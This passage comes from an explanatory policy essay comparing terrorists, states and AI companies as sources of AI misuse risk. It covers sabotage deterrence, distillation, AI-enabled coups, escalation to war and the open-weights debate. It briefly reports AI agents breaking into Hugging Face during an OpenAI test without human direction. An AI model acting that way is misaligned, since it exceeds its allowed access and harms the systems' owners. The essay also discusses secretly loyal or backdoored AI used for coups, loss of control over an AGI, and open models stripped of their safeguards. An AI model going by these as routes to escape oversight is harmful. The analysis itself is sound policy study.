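|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Usually no more than $1 million for one operation, in line with RAND's three lower grades of attacker | Up to billions of dollars, armies and intelligence agencies | Billions of dollars, leading researchers and huge data centres |
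| Numbers | Many groups and an unknown number of individuals | About 200, few of them near the frontier of AI | A handful at the frontier |
| Motive | Anything from money to human extinction | Mostly security and advantage | Mostly profit and winning the race; possibly personal power |
| Access to frontier models | Accounts, theft, or waiting for open-weight models | Purchase, theft, legal compulsion or their own models | Complete, including unreleased models |
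| Deterrability | Low for people who expect to die or to stay hidden; higher for criminals | Fairly high if others can trace the attack | Fairly high while courts and regulators can act |
| Worst plausible harm | An engineered pandemic | Nuclear war or a lasting global tyranny | Loss of control over an AGI, or a seizure of power |

Non-state actors have fewer resources and less access than states or companies, but they are more worrying because they are more numerous and harder to deter. A government that releases a pathogen risks killing its own population and provoking retaliation. Neither risk would deter a small group with no territory and no wish to survive. Extreme motives are also more likely to be found among millions of individuals than among 200 governments, whose leaders usually want their countries to survive.

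Poor access to advanced AI may hinder some groups less than it appears to. According to War on the Rocks, terrorists who don't mind hitting the wrong people can use less capable open models, which run on fairly simple hardware. An army needs a drone that can tell soldiers from farmers despite camouflage and jamming, but a terrorist attacking a crowded market may not care whom the drone hits. This reasoning doesn't apply to pandemic weapons, because a mediocre design would probably fail.

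### The case for states

Most of the worst outcomes that researchers discuss require the powers of a state. The Center on Long-Term Risk identifies unusually destructive war and expansionist, stable totalitarianism as the two most discussed catastrophes from the misuse of transformative AI. A terrorist group could help start a war, but it couldn't fight a war between nuclear powers, and it would have to become something like a state before it could run a totalitarian regime.

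Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put competition between states at the centre of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state appeared close to overwhelming dominance through AI, other major powers would sabotage its projects to stop it, beginning with espionage and cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the expectation of sabotage could deter states from racing recklessly, much as the expectation of retaliation has deterred nuclear attack.

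"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence for rival states and non-proliferation for terrorists. Non-proliferation would include tracking advanced AI chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. They expect rival states to share an interest in these measures, because a pathogen released by a terrorist could kill people in any country.

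*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses less confidence that states could sabotage each other safely. China and the United States, the two leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons, so bombing a data centre could start a nuclear war. AI could also make a crisis harder to manage, because leaders would have to decide quickly while dealing with huge amounts of machine-generated data. Some of that data would be deceptive, possibly planted by a third party such as a terrorist group without nuclear weapons.

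A state that fears its rival will soon be unbeatable has a reason to attack first. The political scientist James Fearon, whom *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power. Others think that spies would quickly erase any lead. Both arguments imply that fear of a disarming first strike would be mistaken, but a government might still act on it, especially in a crisis.

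Chinese AI companies' use of American models is often cited as evidence that states and the companies they back are the real competitors for frontier AI. The Chinese companies use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) cites one American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

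Distillation is weaker evidence about hostile states than the accusation implies, because the companies have ordinary commercial reasons to want better models. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use by competitors. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as standard practice. Distillation does show that well-organised outsiders can extract much of a model's value from its answers, without access to the weights.

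It also matters for small groups that could never run such an operation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all publish the weights of important models. A terrorist could therefore benefit from a frontier company's work by downloading a model that a foreign competitor had legally published, without either company intending any harm.

### The case for companies

A company that builds an AGI will have it before any thief does. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine the resulting risk of a coup in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Coups have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. AI that could replace these people would remove that obstacle.

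"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three developments that would make a coup easier. A head of state or a company's chief executive could insist on AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems that other institutions, including an army, later adopt. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. The small group behind the coup could be inside a company, a government or both.

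Banerjee and Aarne also single out executives. They worry most about a sudden leap in capability, because it might greatly tempt an executive when no law or board was ready to restrain them. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as evidence of what leaders with too little accountability may do. Volkswagen is the closest parallel. Its engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution only during it, much like a backdoor, and the deception went on for years in a large and heavily regulated company.

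However, none of those three companies tried to take over a country. Fraud to protect a share price is much more common than a coup, and executives of leading AI companies would lose their wealth and influence if an attempt failed. They would also need to deceive or recruit some of the staff who train and test the models. No AI executive is known to have attempted a takeover. The argument about executives depends on how much easier AI would make an attempt, so it is no better tested than the argument about terrorists with an AGI.

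A company with no malicious intent may carelessly release a system it does not understand because a competitor is about to release one. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, the estimated risk from competitive racing fell from 16.6% to 7% when the experts assumed practical precautions. They evidently thought that companies and governments could greatly reduce it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test had no malicious person directing them, and they caused more disruption than any known outsider has.

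The experts in that survey also assigned the most responsibility for addressing nearly all 24 risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. This does not mean they considered these groups the most dangerous. A developer can affect millions of users, including malicious ones, by changing a model once, so it would bear much of the responsibility for prevention even if every attack came from outside.

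### Actors that work together

States often use criminals and other private groups. In 2017 the US Department of Justice charged two officers of Russia's security service, the FSB, with directing and paying two criminal hackers, one of whom had allegedly broken into Yahoo's network. The breach affected at least 500 million accounts, and the same hacker allegedly searched users' email for gift card and credit card numbers to enrich himself. The criminals received money and protection in exchange for skilled labour that the government could deny employing.

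A similar arrangement could lead to the theft of model weights. A criminal group that could not break into a frontier company alone might succeed if an intelligence agency told it about a software flaw. An agency might also recruit a company employee who believed he was selling secrets to a private competitor. Investigators who caught either thief would see what looked like a private crime, and would underestimate the role of states unless they could trace the sponsor.

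Armed groups also depend on states for weapons. Libya supplied the Irish Republican Army, for instance. Kempkey and colleagues cite the US National Academies' conclusion that terrorists could carry out a nuclear attack only if a state helped them, lost control of its materials or collapsed. AI models, unlike plutonium, are easy to copy, so a sponsor could give one to a group at almost no cost. But the sponsor could not then stop the group from passing the model on or using it against the sponsor. That risk may discourage states from sharing their best systems.

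Participants at panels reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) discussed stolen model weights as a strategic danger because many kinds of actor could adapt them. A state that stole a model from a company for its own research might lose it to a corrupt official or another group of hackers, and the state's security could easily be worse than the company's.

An armed group can also do the most damage by drawing states into a war. Kempkey and colleagues break this route into four steps:

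chance of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that escalate × share in which de-escalation fails

In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. If, for illustration, great powers took opposing sides in 10% of them each year, 5% of those escalated seriously, and de-escalation failed 2% of the time, the annual chance of a great-power war by this route would be about 0.6%. If AI shortened the time for decisions and de-escalation failed 4% of the time, the chance would double without any group becoming more capable.

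None of the Cold War's proxy conflicts became a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to crisis management that succeeded, sometimes barely, and not to low underlying risk. Their reading is plausible, but low underlying risk would also explain the absence of such a war.

Dividing the total risk into shares for each actor is misleading because some disasters would need both a state and a non-state actor. If six of ten equally likely disasters need a state and five need a criminal or insider, including three that need both, then states are necessary for 60% of the disasters and non-state actors for 50%, which adds up to 110%. A defence against either kind of actor would prevent the three disasters that need both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly concludes that AI risk doesn't belong to any single threat actor and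 arises from how capable tools interact with institutions and infrastructure.

### How protection can concentrate power

Many measures against small groups make companies and governments more powerful. Letting only a few people use the best models makes it harder for terrorists to misuse them, but also makes it harder for everyone else to check what those few people are doing. Surveillance that could catch a lone attacker planning a pandemic could also catch a dissident organising a strike.

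*AI and Cheap Weapons* argues for accepting much of that drawback. If AI can design cheap, highly lethal weapons and keeps getting cheaper itself, letting it spread would give huge numbers of people the means of mass destruction unless governments intervened first. The argument is strongest for weapons that one person could make and nobody could defend against. It is much weaker for AI that only makes existing crimes easier, since societies already tolerate some crime to avoid a police state.

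Leicht's *Locked Down* describes the resulting political conflict. Powerful AI on ordinary computers would erode the state's monopoly on violence, which people concerned with national security consider intolerable, but many others find the likely interventions almost as appalling. Both dangers are real, and a policy that ignored either could fail badly.

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warned that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to heavy-handed rules, including compulsory data collection, surveillance and limits on distributing models. Its main concern was that such rules would slow American developers and help China. Rules adopted in haste could also give a government or a few companies lasting control over the technology, even if the attack killed relatively few people. Non-state actors would then have contributed to a danger that people usually attribute to states.

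Secrecy inside a company involves a similar trade-off. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that different teams build different parts of a company's data filters, so that no ordinary insider understands the whole system. They acknowledge that this reduces productivity and concentrates power among the few researchers who do understand it.

A simple model shows why neither complete openness nor complete secrecy is likely to be safest. Suppose each person with access to the weights has a 0.1% chance of leaking them. Suppose also that a corrupt executive needs everyone with access to cooperate, and that each person independently has a 10% chance of doing so.

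| People with access | Chance of a leak | Chance that all cooperate with the executive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | Almost zero |

If a leak and a takeover would be equally bad, the total risk is lowest with three people. But the executive may choose loyal colleagues, whose decisions would not be independent, so the risk of a takeover would fall more slowly as people are added. The company could avoid part of this trade-off by letting auditors examine logs and test models without being able to copy the weights. That would add people who could expose a takeover without adding many who could leak the model.

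### The reply from supporters of openness

Supporters of open-weight models reply that restrictions reduce the danger from non-state actors but increase the greater danger from companies and governments. They think AI is more likely to lead to tyranny if a few companies and governments control the best models than if many people have them. They also argue that broad access improves defence because, as Zhang summarises the case, more researchers can examine models, find vulnerabilities and work on safety. Commercial models refused to analyse the Hugging Face intrusion, so the company could do it only with an open-weight model.

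Zhang doubts that the defensive argument will continue to hold, partly because AI is not yet reliable enough for defenders to trust it in the most sensitive systems. He cites early polling in which experts increasingly expected AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term. That polling concerned cybersecurity, and open models offer even less protection against a new pathogen than against a cyberattack.

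Openness spreads power only to a limited extent, because an open-weight model gives a citizen some independence from AI companies but would not make him their equal. If a company had a model six months ahead of anything public and could run a million copies, people with older models on their own computers could do little to stop it from abusing its position. Competition between several strong developers would probably restrain it more. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore favour sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions that can check one another, which does not require giving them to everyone.

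Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, describes such models as wonderful, terrible and inevitable. He counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly altered to remove their safeguards. If powerful open models are inevitable, making them harder to misuse is more useful than debating whether to allow them. One method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that users have less harmful knowledge to unlock. Casper reports that this makes models about ten times as resistant to tampering. Even so, current techniques withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining, which a competent attacker could exceed.

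Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also reject a simple choice between open and closed models. They value open-weight models for their benefits to research and access, but note that nobody can recall one after release. A rule could take account of how much a particular restriction would concentrate power. Removing detailed virology from a public model's training data would hinder someone making a pathogen but would hardly affect a journalist investigating a government, whereas requiring a licence for all advanced AI would hinder both.
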